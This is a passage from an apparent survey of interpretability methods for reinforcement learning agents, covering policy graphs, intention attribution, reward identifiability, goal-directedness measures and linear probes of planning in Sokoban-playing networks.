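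Topin and Veloso also used the graphs to predict actions several steps ahead. The predictions were consistently right when the environment had no randomness. Otherwise, they got steadily worse the more steps ahead they were made. Topin and Veloso took the lack of a sudden drop as a sign that the Markov assumption was reasonable. However, their policies came from an exact planning method and had no memory, so the test measured the errors caused by merging states but not those caused by leaving out the agent's history.

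### CAPS: clustering first and labelling afterwards

A list of feature values is hard for someone outside the field to read. *CAPS* (McCalmone, Le and colleagues, 2022) groups the states first and uses predicates supplied by people only to label the groups. A poor choice of predicates can therefore produce poor labels, but it doesn't change the groups or their probabilities.

CAPS uses fewer than 500 recorded time steps. It adds artificial points spread evenly over the possible states and trains a decision tree to tell the real points from the artificial ones. The branches of the tree close in on regions where real states are dense, and those regions become the nodes. The clustering also takes account of each state's value and the agent's action. Cutting the tree higher up gives fewer, broader nodes, and CAPS chooses the height that minimises

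value error + average action entropy + α · (number of nodes).

The value error measures how far each node's average value is from the value that its outgoing edges imply. Action entropy is low when the agent nearly always takes the same action in a node. The weight α sets the penalty for a larger graph.

The labelling step in CAPS addresses a weakness in Hayes and Shah's method, which includes a predicate only if it holds in every state of the group, so a single exception can exclude it. In a pole-balancing task, McCalmone and colleagues found a node for which that method produced no description at all. CAPS keeps any predicate that holds in more than a set share of the states. It joins two predicates with "and" if they tend to occur together, and otherwise with "or". CAPS described the same node accurately but not very informatively, as one where the pole is upright, the cart is moving in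 either direction, and the cart is left of centre or central.

To test fidelity, the researchers compared each graph's actions with the agent's over about 2,000 steps in each of five environments. CAPS matched or beat two earlier graph methods in every environment except a small grid world, where Topin and Veloso's method could in effect memorise the action for each state.

They also recruited 120 online workers for a study using Mountain Car, a task in which a car has too little power to climb a hill directly and has to rock back and forth to build up speed. The workers saw either one frame and one graph or a frame alone. They chose the node that matched the frame and then, after learning the correct node, predicted the next action.

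| Graph | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPS | 78% | 87% | 70% |
| Zahavy and colleagues (2016) | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| Topin and Veloso | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| None | – | 3% | – |

The paper's abstract gives 80% for CAPS and 10% for the next best method, but those figures cover only the 20 workers who took longest in each group. The CAPS graph had sentences on its nodes, while Topin and Veloso's had no such labels and Zahavy and colleagues' had pictures. The difference may come mostly from the labels, so even the full results don't show that CAPS groups states better. Someone who knows the correct node can also read the action off the graph, so the action question mainly tests whether the graph is legible.

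### Meta-states and strategic states

In *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2023) present Strategic State eXplanation (SSX), a method that groups states if the agent is likely to travel between them under its policy. They call each group a meta-state. They argue that grouping states by shared actions divides them too finely, because an agent may go up, left and up again while doing one thing, such as crossing a room.

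SSX gives each possible move from s to s′ a length of −log f(s, s′), where f is the probability that the agent makes that move. Adding these lengths is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the shortest path between two states is also the likeliest. SSX uses these paths to give each state a position x, with well-connected states close together. It then chooses the meta-states Φ that minimise

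Σ [(x − c)² − η · C(s, Φ)],

where the sum runs over all states, c is the centre of the state's group, and C(s, Φ) counts the likeliest paths out of the group that pass through s. The weight η controls how strongly these exits affect the grouping. Within each meta-state, SSX then picks a few strategic states that lie on many outgoing paths but are far from one another. They serve as candidate subgoals.

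In a grid with four rooms, the meta-states matched the rooms almost perfectly and the strategic states were the doors. The researchers also tried a game much like the invented key-and-door example, with a convolutional network as the policy. The game has too many states to list, so they used only states within six moves of a starting point. The strategic states showed an agent trained with a locked door looking for the key and then getting it, and an agent trained with an unlocked door facing the door and then going through.

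The researchers themselves added those descriptions to the pictures. They also chose the number of meta-states partly by whether people could understand the result, so it is less surprising that the groups look sensible.

Their user study used two agents in a small version of Pac-Man, one trained to eat food and the other to hunt the ghost. Participants looked at explanations from SSX or from VIPER, which approximates a policy with a decision tree, and answered "eat", "hunt" or "unclear". The researchers received 37 responses and removed five that were probably duplicates. Participants were more accurate with SSX (p = 0.01), and chose "unclear" for less than 5% of the SSX explanations and more than 25% of the VIPER ones. However, they already knew the two possible goals, which is much easier than having to identify a goal without being given any options.

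### State machines extracted from an agent's memory

The methods so far group states of the environment, so they can miss what an agent remembers. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, instead took the graph's nodes from the agent's memory. A recurrent network carries a list of numbers from one step to the next, and the researchers wanted to reduce that list to a small number of distinct memory states.

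Koul and colleagues trained one small network to compress the agent's memory and another to compress the features the agent extracts from each image. Each network passes its input through a narrow layer whose units can only be −1, 0 or 1, then reconstructs the original numbers. They inserted both networks into the agent. If performance dropped, they trained the combined network to match the original agent's action probabilities. They then ran it and recorded every memory state, observation and transition. The result is a Moore machine, a graph in which each memory state has an action and the next observation determines which memory state follows. A standard algorithm then merged states and observations where this didn't change the machine's behaviour.

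On artificial tasks with a known answer, this method recovered the smallest correct machine in all but one setting. One task required only observations, one required only memory, and one required both. In the Atari game Pong, the smallest machine had 3 memory states and 10 kinds of observation, and it got the perfect score of 21. Each observation led to the same action whatever the memory state, so the researchers concluded that the policy's actions depended only on the current observation. In Bowling, the machine followed a fixed sequence of actions regardless of its observations.

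Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, later found that merging states had hidden how such policies work. Frames that looked quite different to a person ended up in one state, because the merging algorithm preserves the machine's actions but not the meaning of its states. The researchers instead simplified the unmerged machines while keeping the decision points, the states where the next step depends on the observation. For example, they replaced a long unbranched sequence with a single arrow.

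They then removed branches at the decision points and checked whether the score fell. The table gives the results for the smaller of two compression-layer settings.

| Task | Decision points before | Decision points after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Boxing | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Breakout | 4 | 0 | 404 | 404 |
| Bowling | 5 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Pac-Man | 43 | 0 | 3,060 | 3,060 |
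| Seaquest | 46 | 0 | 2,580 | 2,580 |
| Space Invaders | 102 | 0 | 1,820 | 1,820 |
| CartPole | 6 | 2 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | 9 | 2 | −77.1 | −80.7 |
| Lunar Lander | 195 | 184 | 180.4 | 172.2 |

All seven Atari machines could play a fixed sequence of actions without using screen input and perform just as well. The three control tasks still required decisions based on the agent's observations.

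The same Pong recordings can be described by two very different machines. The unmerged machine had 383 memory states, 369 kinds of observation and no decision points, so it was one long sequence of actions. Merging reduced it to 3 states and 12 kinds of observation, and the resulting machine appears to react to the screen. Because the game had no randomness and nearly every step had its own observation, a table from observations to actions worked just as well as a table from time steps to actions.

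Neither machine shows how the original network plays Pong. That a machine can succeed without branches shows that the observations were unnecessary in a game that never varied, but the network may still use them. Adding small random changes to the game would help test this, since a fixed sequence of actions would soon fail. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that their approach reaches its limits as environments become more random.

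### Agents that act from the graph

A policy graph can also control an agent, called a surrogate. At each step, the surrogate finds the node for the current state and either samples an action from P(a | z) or takes the most likely one. If the current state has no node, the surrogate can use the most similar node in the graph. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues say that surrogates from earlier policy-graph research behaved comparably to the original agents. The extracted Moore machines are also surrogates.

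If the surrogate scores lower than the original agent, the graph has lost information that matters for the reward, but its description of the tasks can still be accurate. In the 1,000-run graph, for example, "no key" covers every layout, so the moves recorded there might split evenly among the four directions. A surrogate that sampled from those moves would wander at random and rarely find the key, and one that always took the most common move would walk into a wall and stay there. The graph would still be correct that the original agent gets the key in 90% of runs.

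A large drop in score can also come from a single rare state. In Breakout, the original network of Koul and colleagues scored 773, but the machines extracted from it scored only 377 to 423. The player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board, and the machines never did. They could still represent ordinary play correctly. Pruning rare edges from a policy graph can cause the same failure, because an action that occurs once in a thousand steps may be needed to continue the run.

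An equal score is weak evidence that the description is faithful, because a key-seeking surrogate would match the red-seeking agent in every training level. A higher score is a warning sign, because it means the surrogate differs from the agent it is supposed to describe.

*Mental Model Alignment* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turns recordings of Atari agents into behaviour trees, which break a plan into subtasks and specify what to do if one fails. The method looks for the step that, when hidden, makes the rest of the recording hardest to reconstruct, and treats that step as a subgoal. It then builds a main plan from runs that contain the subgoal and a backup plan from runs that don't, and repeats the process within each. The trees scored higher than the original network in Pong (18.9 compared with 17.9) and Freeway (30.0 compared with 29.1), but lower in Boxing (70.9 compared with 74.8).

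The method gives more weight to recordings with high returns when it evaluates its trees, and it fills in the lowest level of each tree from the best recording available. This makes sense for building a good player, but the tree may describe the agent's best runs rather than its usual ones. For the key agent, the tree could leave out the 180 runs that end with the key in hand and the door still shut.

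*CausalXRL* (2026) learns causal graphs from 200 recorded episodes of trained agents in environments including CartPole and Lunar Lander. The graphs are meant to stand in for the policy by matching its behaviour over the recorded runs, not to describe the agent's internal reasoning. An arrow in a graph is therefore not evidence that the network itself represents the two things the arrow connects.

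## Inferring goals and intentions from behaviour

A policy graph gives the probability of each next step, but the claim that an agent is trying to reach the exit concerns an event that may be many steps away. To support such a claim from behaviour alone, people have to propose or infer a goal and check how well it explains the agent's actions.

### From a guessed desire to an intention

In the method of Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, someone who knows the task first guesses a desire d that the agent may have. The desire consists of a set of abstract states S_d and an action a_d that would fulfil it in those states. In the cooking game Overcooked, the desire to serve soup covers all states in which the agent holds soup and faces the serving area, and the action is "interact".

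The graph provides two quick checks on a proposed desire: how often the agent is in a state where it could fulfil the desire, and how often it takes the desired action there. In one kitchen, an agent trained to work with an imitation of a human player never reached a state where it could fulfil any of the proposed desires. The pair scored points only because the agent's partner did all the work.

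Agents spend most of their time outside these regions, so the researchers also calculate an intention value for every state:

I_d(s) = Σₚ P(p) · P(a_d | last state of p).

The sum covers every path p that starts at s, ends at a state in S_d and does not fulfil the desire on the way. P(p) is the product of the probabilities along the path. The result is the chance that the agent will fulfil the desire at some point after s.

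Loops make the number of paths infinite, so the program works backwards. It gives each state in S_d the value P(a_d | s), multiplies that value by the probability of each transition into the state, and passes the result back to the state where the transition began. It then repeats this for earlier states. The program stops following a path when its contribution falls below a cut-off, usually 0.0001. It also passes nothing back through a step that fulfils the desire, because otherwise it would compute the expected number of successes, which can exceed 1.

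The user then sets a commitment threshold C between 0 and 1 and attributes an intention to the agent only in states where I_d(s) is at least C.

### The key agent's intention to reach the exit

In the 1,000 runs of the key agent, the probabilities of getting the key, opening the door and reaching the exit were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95. The chance of reaching the exit is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.684 at the start, 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 with the key, and 0.95 with the door open. With a threshold of 0.7, we would say the agent intends to reach the exit only once it has the key.

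This calculation treats the goal as a state to reach, as *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) does in its definition of intention. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues' definition requires a final action. For the key agent, this action would be moving onto the exit from a neighbouring square, but a graph with three concepts has no node for "next to the exit". If we treat "step onto the exit" as a single action available whenever the door is open, the exact formula gives the same three values. For example, the agent has a 7.5% chance of getting the key on each step and an 11 in 12 chance of still having no key afterwards, so adding up the paths of every length gives 0.075 / (1 − 11/12) = 0.9.

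The cut-off can spoil this agreement. Suppose the runs spend 9,000 steps in "has the key" and 7,200 in "door is open", so the chances of moving on are 8% and 9.5% per step. Even the shortest path from "no key" to the exit has a probability of only 0.075 × 0.08 × 0.095 = 0.00057. The program drops most longer paths because each falls below 0.0001, although together they account for most of the total. Followed literally, the published procedure gives about 0.20 at the start instead of 0.684, and 0.71 with the key instead of 0.76. Ignoring steps that stay in the same node, as the simple calculation does, avoids the problem.

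Even the exact value depends on the Markov assumption. For the version of the key agent that remembers where the door is, the chance of reaching the exit with the key in hand is 0.91 if it has already passed the door and 0.61 if it hasn't, but the graph gives 0.76 for both.

The value also depends on the agent's luck, not just its behaviour. If a sticking lock caused all the failures at the door, repairing the lock would raise the starting value to 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. We would then attribute the intention to the agent from the first step, even though its policy had not changed.

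### Answers to "what", "how" and "why"

The program answers "What do you intend to do?" by listing every desire whose value reaches the threshold. It answers "How do you plan to do it?" by repeatedly picking the next state with the highest intention value, along with the action that leads there. Another version samples possible paths, including ones that fail.

"Why would you take this action?" depends on how much action a changes the intention value on average:

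Σ P(s′ | s, a) · I_d(s′) − I_d(s).

A positive result counts as a reason for the action. If the result isn't positive, the action may still be a gamble, like buying a lottery ticket, so the program reports the chance of an increase and its likely size. If no desire on the list explains the action, the program labels it unintentional, though the agent may have a reason that isn't on the list.

In one example, a cooking agent held a dish in front of a finished pot. The "what" answer was that the agent intended to serve soup, with a value of 0.82. The "how" answer was to fill the dish, go right, go down and hand over the soup, with the value rising to 0.89 and then 1.0. The "why" answer for filling the dish was a 99% chance of an expected increase of 0.01.

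That increase is tiny for an action the agent clearly needs to take, because I_d(s) is an average over the agent's own choices and so already accounts for its usual action. If an agent always takes the same action in a state outside S_d, the average increase is exactly zero. The "why" answer therefore compares an action with what the agent usually does, and gives little information about whether the action is necessary.

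The method can't properly answer "Why didn't you do something else?" either. If the agent rarely or never took the alternative, the recordings don't show where it would have led.

### Reliability and interpretability

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues measure interpretability as the share of time in which they can attribute an intention to the agent. Reliability is the average intention value during that time, or the estimated chance that the agent will fulfil an attributed intention. A higher threshold makes explanations more reliable but leaves more behaviour unexplained. With the step counts above and the exact intention values, the key agent gives:

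| Threshold | Where we attribute the intention | Interpretability | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Everywhere before the exit | 100% | 78% |
| 0.7 | Once the agent has the key | 57% | 84% |
| 0.8 | Once the door is open | 26% | 95% |

Reliability can't be lower than the threshold, because it is the average of only the values that reach the threshold. It is also calculated from the same graph as the intentions, not by counting successes in new runs, so any error in the graph also affects reliability.

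For Overcooked, the researchers built each graph from 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps and used a threshold of 0.5. In a kitchen where one agent must pass ingredients to the other over a counter, they could attribute an intention to the agent beside the pots 77% of the time, with a reliability of 91%. In a cramped kitchen, they could do this only about 15% of the time for the agents that delivered soup, which appeared idle for most of the game.

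An agent that moved at random also had high reliability, because in a few states random moves were likely to fulfil a desire eventually. The agent spent less than 0.1% of its time in those states, so high reliability is poor evidence of purpose unless interpretability is also high.

Periods with no attributed intention can be informative. In one run, the agent beside the pots had none for about 80 steps, while both pots were full of soup and its partner was putting onions on the counter instead of passing a plate. Later, the agent got stuck trying to pick up an onion while holding soup, a situation that never occurred in the recordings used to build the graph.

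In *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 830 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each. At a threshold of 0.5, they could attribute at least one intention 75.7% of the time, with a reliability of 92.0%. Much of that time, the intention was ordinary lane keeping. They attributed the intention to let a pedestrian cross at a crosswalk only 1.0% of the time.

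One scene shows how the method can go wrong. When another vehicle cut in, the graph gave a value of 0.589 for the intention to move into the right-hand lane. The best action for this intention was to accelerate to the right, but the car braked. It was probably avoiding a collision, a desire the researchers had not included in their list. The intention to change lanes to the left also appeared too late because part of a lane divider was missing from the map. A reader could easily have mistaken the effect of this map error for a fact about the car's plans.

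### Inferring a reward instead

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recorded behaviour and a model of how the agent plans, rather than a list of desires, and looks for a reward function that would lead such a planner to behave this way. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that many reward functions often fit equally well, even with unlimited data, in which case the reward is only "partially identifiable".

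The best-known cause is potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with zero for states that end the run, and change the reward R to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole run, the added terms cancel from one step to the next, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The policy can't affect the starting state s₀, so the same policies remain optimal.

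Suppose the key agent earns 1 at the exit and nothing elsewhere, with γ = 0.99. Let Φ be 1 while the agent has the key, and 0 before that and at the exit. The new reward is 0.99 for picking up the key, −0.01 for each later step before the exit, and 0 for reaching the exit. Someone reading the first reward would say that the agent wants to get out, while someone reading the second might say that it wants the key but dislikes carrying it. But both rewards give the same return for every run, so no recording could be evidence for one description over the other.

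Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. Skalse and colleagues call it harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same answer to the question being asked. Potential shaping is harmless for predicting what an optimal agent will do, though it can mislead a reader about the agent's goals. More seriously, the data don't constrain rewards for events that never occur in them. Rewards for reaching keys and for reaching red objects therefore fit the key agent's training levels equally well.

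In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) tried to make rewards easier to read by searching for the simplest equivalent reward. They took a ten-by-ten grid with a reward of 1 on a single square and disguised that reward with potential shaping. They recovered something close to the original by preferring rewards that were close to zero or changed little from step to step. The method worked less well on rewards learned from demonstrations or from comparisons between runs, which stayed noisy. This suggests that these rewards contained real errors as well as shaping. Even when the method works, finding a simple, readable reward is no evidence that the agent represents its goal that way.

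### Scoring how well a goal predicts actions

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how far an agent's behaviour looks like the pursuit of a proposed goal. Its measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares predictions of the agent's behaviour based on that goal with random guessing.

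The goal takes the form of a utility function U, which gives each outcome a score. The researchers build a range of model policies that pursue U with different levels of skill, each as random as its average utility allows. For a single decision, the probability of action a in state s is proportional to

exp(β · E[U | s, a]).

With β = 0 the model acts at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more reliably. MEG uses the β that best predicts the agent's actions:

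MEG = max_β E[Σ (log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n))].

Here π_β is the model policy, n is the number of available actions, and the sum covers all the agent's decisions.

For example, a mouse has to go left or right to reach some cheese and chooses correctly 80% of the time. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best model gives the correct choice a probability of 80%, so its average log-probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and so does a mouse that always avoids it, because β can be negative.

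The researchers then tested MEG in a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. They made the goal easier to reach by enlarging it from one square to four. For each size, they measured the MEG of an optimal policy, first with the true reward and then with a utility function fitted to maximise the score.

| Squares in the goal | MEG with the true reward | MEG with a fitted utility |
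|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

All four policies were optimal, but the score with the true reward fell by about half as the goal became easier. More policies do well when the goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The score with a fitted utility stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, and a utility that rewards only those squares predicts its route better than the true reward does.

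In another test, a policy that moved randomly 10% of the time scored only 2.4 with the true reward but 26.1 with a fitted utility. The low score is probably partly because MEG's model policies make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas this policy moves randomly as often beside the cliff as elsewhere.

A low MEG score can mean that the agent acts at random, that the goal is easy, that the agent's mistakes don't fit the model, or that it is pursuing a goal other than those tested. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat MEG as a measure of evidence, and warn that a low score doesn't show that an agent has no goals.

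High MEG scores also need careful interpretation, because any agent that always acts the same way in a given state gets the maximum score for the "goal" of taking exactly the actions it takes. Calculating MEG requires running other policies in the environment, so recordings alone are not enough.

MEG can't show whether an agent wants something for its own sake, either. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's choices affect an outcome only through some intermediate state, the agent will look at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the outcome. The key agent's early moves affect whether it reaches the exit only through opening the door, so they will look at least as directed towards opening the door as towards reaching the exit.

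### Is it anthropomorphic to talk about intentions?

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe the proposed desires as anthropomorphism by a human observer. People readily see purposes in behaviour, especially in games they know how to play, and a few recordings are enough to convince them. The researchers hope to use this habit while checking each guess against many runs. But a desire's name can imply more than the data support. For example, Montese and colleagues list a desire to "ignore" stop signs, which covers any action near a sign other than braking or stopping, so the label would also fit a car that never detected the sign.

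Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score like MEG shows only how well a chosen formal model fits the system. They imagine a mouse that falls into a black hole whichever way it moves, so random movement is also the best way to reach the hole. They say whether the mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how we formalise its influence on the outcome. The example is a weak objection to MEG, however, because if every action leads to the same utility, the only model policy is the random one, and the score is zero whatever the mouse does.

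A more serious problem is how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or simply to stop being hungry. We can always add another condition to a goal, and the recorded behaviour may fit both versions. Similarly, the key agent's behaviour may fit both "key" and "red object" as its goal.

MEG's framework assumes a single agent, while real agents often respond to one another. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. The intention graphs for Overcooked avoid this by treating the partner as part of the environment, so an agent's "intention" to serve soup can disappear because its partner stops passing plates.

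MacDermott and colleagues base their defence on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing mental states to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. On this view, saying that an agent wants to reach the exit need not imply that it has any human-like experience, and the claim can be true to a greater or lesser degree. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the result depends on which goals and variables people choose, as MacDermott and colleagues also accept. But a measure that depends on those choices can still show that one goal predicts an agent's actions better than another.

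The strength of the defence depends on what goal-based predictions are compared with. MEG compares them with random guessing, which is easy to beat. A policy graph's table of action probabilities also beats random guessing, without mentioning goals. Intention values are calculated from that table, so they can't improve its predictions of the recorded runs. Describing behaviour in terms of intentions becomes useful if it predicts what the agent does in situations the table doesn't cover, or if it predicts about as well as the table with a much shorter description.

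MacDermott and colleagues suggest that looking inside the network could help identify the variables an agent's goals depend on, and they hope to apply MEG to a network's hidden states. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that this would not settle how finely to specify a goal. Even so, the key agent's activations might show whether it responds to the key's shape or its colour.

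## Finding plans in the activations of game-playing networks

Researchers who study a network's activations usually first test whether they can read a concept from them, such as where the agent will go next. They then change the activations and check whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. Much of the most detailed evidence comes from the puzzle game Sokoban.

### How a linear probe works

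At any moment, a layer of the network holds a list of activations g. A linear probe has a weight vector wₖ, a list of the same length, for each possible answer k. It multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results to get a score for that answer:

lₖ = wₖ · g.

The probe picks the answer with the highest score. Suppose the key agent had only three activations, (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe were used to predict whether the agent will pick up the key within five steps. With weights (1, 0, 2) for "yes" and (0, −1, 1) for "no", the scores are 3 and 1.5, so the probe answers "yes".

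To find the weights, researchers run the agent, save its activations at each step and label each step with the correct answer. If the question is about the future, they add the labels after the run ends. They then use logistic regression, a standard method, to adjust the weights until the correct answers tend to score highest. The agent's own network stays the same.

### What to compare a probe's score with

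A probe's high score means little by itself, because the concept may be obvious from the screen. The most useful control is a second probe that receives the raw observation instead of the activations. If it does just as well, the first probe's score doesn't show that the network computes the concept. Researchers also keep probes small, since a large one might compute the concept itself, and test them on levels not used in training.

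Accuracy can be misleading when one answer is very common. In the main Sokoban study, the correct label for about 80% of squares is "never", so a probe that always answered "never" would be about 80% accurate. The researchers therefore used macro F1. For each answer, precision P is the share of the probe's uses of that answer that are correct, and recall R is the share of true cases that the probe finds. The F1 score is

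F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

and macro F1 is its average over all the answers. The probe that always says "never" scores about 0.89 for that answer and 0 for the other four, so its macro F1 is only 0.18.

### Why decodable does not mean used

Information is decodable if a probe can read it from the activations, but the rest of the network may not use it. For example, the key agent's first layers might encode the position of a blue ball because they process the whole image, even if the ball never affects a move. A probe can also rely on activations that only correlate with the concept.

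An activation intervention tests whether the policy uses what the probe reads. The simplest version adds the concept's own weight vector to the activations:

g′ = g + α · wₖ.

Adding αwₖ to the activations raises the score for answer k by α‖wₖ‖², where α sets the strength of the change. The network then continues its computation from the altered activations. If the policy depends on this information, the agent should behave as though k were true. Researchers compare the result with the effect of adding a random vector of similar length, because any large change might disrupt the agent's behavior.

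A failed intervention is hard to interpret. The change may be too weak to have an effect, or so strong that the activations are unlike any the network has processed before. Other activations may also still conflict with the new value.

A successful intervention doesn't show that the concept's label is right. A probe trained on the key agent's usual levels can't distinguish "key" from "red object", so adding its vector to the activations could attract both the key-seeking agent and the red-seeking one.

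### Two concepts in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays on an eight-by-eight grid with four boxes. The agent is model-free, which means it has no built-in component for predicting the results of its actions. It uses a recurrent design called DRC, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Before each move, the network runs its three layers three times, and each pass is called a tick. Each layer has 32 activations for each square of the board.

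Bush and colleagues guessed that an agent planning in Sokoban would keep track of two things about each square:

- Agent approach direction: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it won't do so again in this level.
- Box push direction: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

With up, down, left and right, each concept has five possible answers. A probe that reads only the activations for one square therefore needs 32 × 5 = 160 weights. The researchers also trained probes on three-by-three blocks of squares, which need 1,440 weights. They used 3,000 runs for training and 1,000 runs on other levels for testing. Averaging the F1 scores that they report for the five answers gives these results, with the range covering the three layers:

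| Concept | Squares the probe reads | Macro F1 from activations | Macro F1 from the raw board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction | 1 | 0.80–0.86 | 0.23 |
| Agent approach direction | 9 | 0.88–0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box push direction | 1 | 0.87–0.93 | 0.25 |
| Box push direction | 9 | 0.94–0.95 | 0.52 |

The one-square baseline is easy to beat because the contents of a single square reveal little about where the agent will go. The nine-square baseline is a better test, and the activation probes still score much higher. Reading the extra squares helps the baseline far more than it helps the activation probes, which suggests that the network stores information about each square's future mostly in the activations at that square.

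### Watching a plan form

Decoding every square at once gives a map of arrows. The arrows usually form routes from boxes to targets, though some maps have gaps or mistakes. Bush and colleagues treat this map as the agent's plan. It supports task-level descriptions such as "the agent will push the left-hand box to the top target", which the researchers can check before the agent moves.

In their examples, routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time. Some maps first show two boxes going to the same target, then switch one to another target. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the arrows changed to go around it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the map changed in some levels but not in others. Routes formed even in levels where the researchers had removed the agent. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often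 each behavior occurs.

The researchers also made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 runs, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. The decoded maps became better predictions of what the agent later did. In another test, they built levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that has another box at its far end. The agent solved at least half of the levels with two-square corridors without any extra time, but it needed to stand still for three steps to solve half of those with 14-square corridors. We would expect this if the network has to extend a route back from the far end of the corridor before the route can affect the first move.

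### Steering the agent onto a longer route

Bush and colleagues then built two sets of 200 levels, making each set by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. In the Agent-Shortcut levels, the agent can walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one. In the Box-Shortcut levels, it can push one box to its target by a short route or a long one. Without intervention, it takes the short route in both sets.

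To change this, they added the vector for "never" to the squares on the short route at every step. They also added the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route until the agent set off along it. They counted an intervention as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Shortcut, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
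| Agent-Shortcut, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box-Shortcut, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box-Shortcut, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well in the Agent-Shortcut levels. Their success rates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 to 38 percentage points over five sets, so some of them must have worked often. Disturbing the short path may sometimes send the agent the other way. The contrast is more convincing for boxes in layer 3, at 80.6% compared with 4.1%.

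The researchers also used the vectors to improve the agent's play. They built 200 levels that the agent always failed without extra time at the start. Adding the right arrows let it solve levels it would otherwise have failed. This improvement is stronger evidence than making the agent take a detour, because random damage to a network rarely makes it solve harder puzzles.

### A plan that the agent uses, but little sign of search

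In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own network with the same design and tested it on difficult standard levels instead of specially built ones. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and say a network "causally represents" a plan if a simple model can read the plan from the activations and editing the activations changes the agent's later actions to match the edit.

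Their intervention makes the smallest change that raises a probe's score to a chosen value α:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − p · h) / ‖p‖²,

where h is the list of activations and p is the probe's weight vector. For direction probes, they also set the scores of the other answers to zero. They then measured how often the agent's action changed as intended. The last column uses a more generous measure, which for boxes counts a success if the agent accepts any of the three other directions without getting a box stuck.

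| What the probe reads | F1 | Average effect | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box moves | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of agent moves | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to be moved | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to be filled | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The third row shows why a probe's score isn't enough to establish that the network uses the information the probe detects. A task-level description should include which box is next, and the probe predicts this slightly better than it predicts the agent's own moves. Yet editing the activations along that probe's direction hardly ever changes what the agent does. The network may compute the next box from its planned routes without storing it as a separate fact that guides its moves.

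The box-direction probe could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. It also helped to explain why the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. During these circles, the F1 score of the decoded plan rose by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 at similar times in other runs. Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. The activations suggest that circling gives the network more time to complete its plan, whereas someone with only recordings would probably describe it as aimless.

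Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish having a plan from searching for one. They define search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They saw plans change over time, but found no sign that several existed at once and could not train a probe to read each plan's value. The extra time a level needed was also unrelated to how much work A*, a standard search algorithm, had to do to solve it. They conclude with low confidence that the network doesn't search in this sense, but note that it could be searching in a way their tests would miss.

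### Reading the plan without a probe

In the network they trained, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later traced how the plan forms. The network has 96 channels, 32 in each layer, each with one activation per square. The researchers inspected all the channels by hand and found that 59, which they call path channels, carry parts of the plan. For example, a high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box right from that square.

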